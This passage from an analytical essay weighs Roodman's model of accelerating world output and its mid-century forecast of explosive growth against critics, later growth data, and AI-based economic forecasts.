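- about 80% that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth
- about 75% that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it

The product is 27%, which Davidson rounds to 30% after a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI. He says that on another day he might choose 15% or 60%. Long-run history supports the second judgement, because it suggests that growth accelerates when the labour supply can expand with output. None of the three depends on 2047. The first dates from 2021, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

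Holden Karnofsky, another colleague, draws a looser conclusion from the same history. *This Can't Go On*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that today's growth cannot last another 10,000 years. At 3% a year, output would multiply by about 10^128, and the galaxy does not contain enough atoms to support that. Growth must therefore slow, explode or collapse at some point. But 3% growth until 2100 would multiply output only about ninefold, so the argument gives little reason to expect the change this century. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the same blog, calls the historical data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration.

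### Critics and replies

Garfinkel's main objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and the discussion below it is that economic history is too varied for such a simple law. He would find it very surprising if one variable, a noise term and a few fixed parameters described ten thousand years well. Mobile foragers can accumulate little capital, for example, while farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Roodman replies that ignoring such details can improve forecasts, as Kahneman and Tversky found, at least for the immediate future. This is a good reason to try a simple model, but a weaker reason to trust its forecasts eighty years ahead.

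Garfinkel also ran a regression on world population up to 1700. The range for the exponent corresponding to B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so the growth rate may not have risen with population. Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B is 1, as Kremer had found, although any positive B leads to infinity. Both points are fair. The top of the range is also close to Roodman's estimate, so the data before 1700 are too weak to distinguish steady growth from the acceleration in the preferred fit.

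Anyone who treats the industrial revolution as a single break has to explain why growth changed so much within a few centuries. Garfinkel lists differences in energy, transport, education, institutions and research. Christiano replies that having so many causes makes gradual acceleration more likely, because separate causes would normally change at different times. Garfinkel answers that historians generally believe these causes did change together, perhaps because some set off others.

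Another objection to the forecast is that no large economy has ever grown at close to 30% a year. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed before. In Roodman's series, growth first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Past growth rates are therefore not an upper limit, but the forecast also depends on the next tenfold increase coming much faster than the last. The evidence for that acceleration is just two intervals, of about 6,400 and 500 years.

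The two sides disagree more about the history than about the forecast. Christiano does not trust the model's explosion dates or probabilities, and says that Roodman doesn't either. Christiano concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from history alone, but that is still a large change for anyone who expected the future to resemble recent decades. Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in separate episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

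Hanson's sequence of exponential phases implies a much more sudden acceleration. In a May 2000 revision of his paper, he assumes that the industrial phase will last for as many doublings of output as one of the earlier economic phases did. The next jump comes in 1963, 2032 or 2066 in one version of the model, and in 1976 or 1996 in the version he prefers. Three of these five dates have passed. In the preferred version, the economy would double every one to three weeks after the jump. The model expects steady growth before a jump, so the lack of acceleration since 1960 is weaker evidence against a future jump than against Roodman's equation. But the preferred version also has growth speeding up within the industrial phase until output doubles every 6.3 years, whereas doubling takes 23 years at 3% growth. Because there are so few past transitions to learn from, Hanson's dates deserve even less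 trust than Roodman's.

### Combining the model with steady growth

Suppose someone gives a probability p to Roodman's model being right and the rest to steady growth of 3% a year. Allowing for imprecise parameters, the model gives about a 99.8% chance of infinite output by 2100. Steady growth gives none. The combined chance is

p × 0.998 + (1 − p) × 0 ≈ p

If p, the weight given to the model, is 20%, the chance of an explosion by 2100 is also about 20%. Moving the model's median date from 2047 to 2060 would hardly change this. A forecast to 2100 therefore depends almost entirely on how much one trusts the equation, which one cannot determine from the equation itself.

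Roodman points out that even a tiny p makes the expected value of future output infinite. This follows from the model allowing output to become infinite, which cannot happen. If physical limits cap output at 10,000 times today's level, a p of 1% makes expected output in 2100 about 110 times today's. With a cap of 100 times, it is only about 10 times. The result depends mostly on the cap, and the GWP data contain no information about that. A small p is still a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, but it does not determine how much weight they should get.

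Growth since 1960 should lower p, because growth has slowed while the model predicts acceleration. Output has not fallen short overall, though. Under the preferred parameters, the median forecast from 1960 for output in 2019 is about $50 trillion, well below the actual $73.6 trillion.

| Period | Model's median forecast of yearly growth | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 5.0% |
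| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 7.6% | 3.0% |

Each forecast starts from actual output at the beginning of the period. A simple alternative model predicts that growth in each period equals growth in the previous one, with independent yearly swings of 1.4 percentage points. Across all seven periods, the actual figures are more than a thousand times as probable under this model as under Roodman's.

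Most of that advantage comes from the model's excessive noise. If the rival has equally large swings, its advantage shrinks to a factor of roughly ten. These calculations are new, and both sides benefit from hindsight, because Roodman fitted his parameters to most of these decades and the 1.4-point figure also comes from them.

| p before this evidence | p if the rival has the same noise | p if the rival has realistic noise |
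|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.01% |

The last column applies only to Roodman's exact equation, including its unrealistic noise term. A different model of accelerating growth could do better. Reducing the noise alone would not work, because the recent shortfall would then be almost impossible under the model. The model would also need slowdowns that last for decades, as in Davidson's growth-multiplier model, and these postpone explosive growth to late in the century or beyond.

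A low p also doesn't imply a low chance of very fast growth. Steady growth is only one alternative to Roodman's equation, and a new technology could end steady growth regardless of how the economy grew over the last sixty years.

### Do forecasts based on AI confirm the date?

Recent economic forecasts of very fast growth are based on what machines can do rather than on ancient GWP. Jones and Tonetti's fast case reaches infinite income around 2060, and Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. These dates fall about a decade either side of 2051, the median from Roodman's model when restarted from 2026. This agreement is limited evidence for the model, because Roodman's four samples give medians from 2041 to 2073, so an AI forecast of almost any date in the middle of the century would seem to agree.

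The forecasts also share much of their theory. All of them rely on output feeding back into the things that produce it, and such a loop tends to give explosive growth soon after it becomes strong enough. The researchers have also influenced one another. In their papers, Roodman thanks Davidson, Karnofsky, Garfinkel and Charles Jones for comments, and Davidson thanks Roodman, Garfinkel and Jones.

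The data are more independent, since GWP figures up to 2019 contain almost no information about AI, and measures of automation do not use population estimates for 5000 BCE. Agreement between the forecasts would therefore support both if the GWP trend could indicate when AI will replace human labour. There may be some connection, since a larger economy can pay for more research. But Roodman's equation does not predict when any particular invention will arrive, so the two forecasts could give the same year without supporting each other.

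Davidson uses forecasts of AI to set when acceleration begins, and GWP history only to indicate how quickly growth might rise afterwards. If AI capable of raising growth is thirty years away, Davidson suggests keeping growth at its present rate for thirty years and only then applying the growth-multiplier model. For a version of that model that weights all periods equally, this moves the median date for explosive growth from 2082 to about 2110. If such AI never arrives, Davidson would trust the conventional forecasts instead.

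Early signs of acceleration could provide more independent evidence. Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether the US economy was approaching explosive growth, using figures such as productivity, wages and capital's share of income. Davidson reports that five pointed away from an explosion and two pointed to one around 2100. Nordhaus's data ended in 2014, so these results cannot show whether more recent AI has changed the trend.
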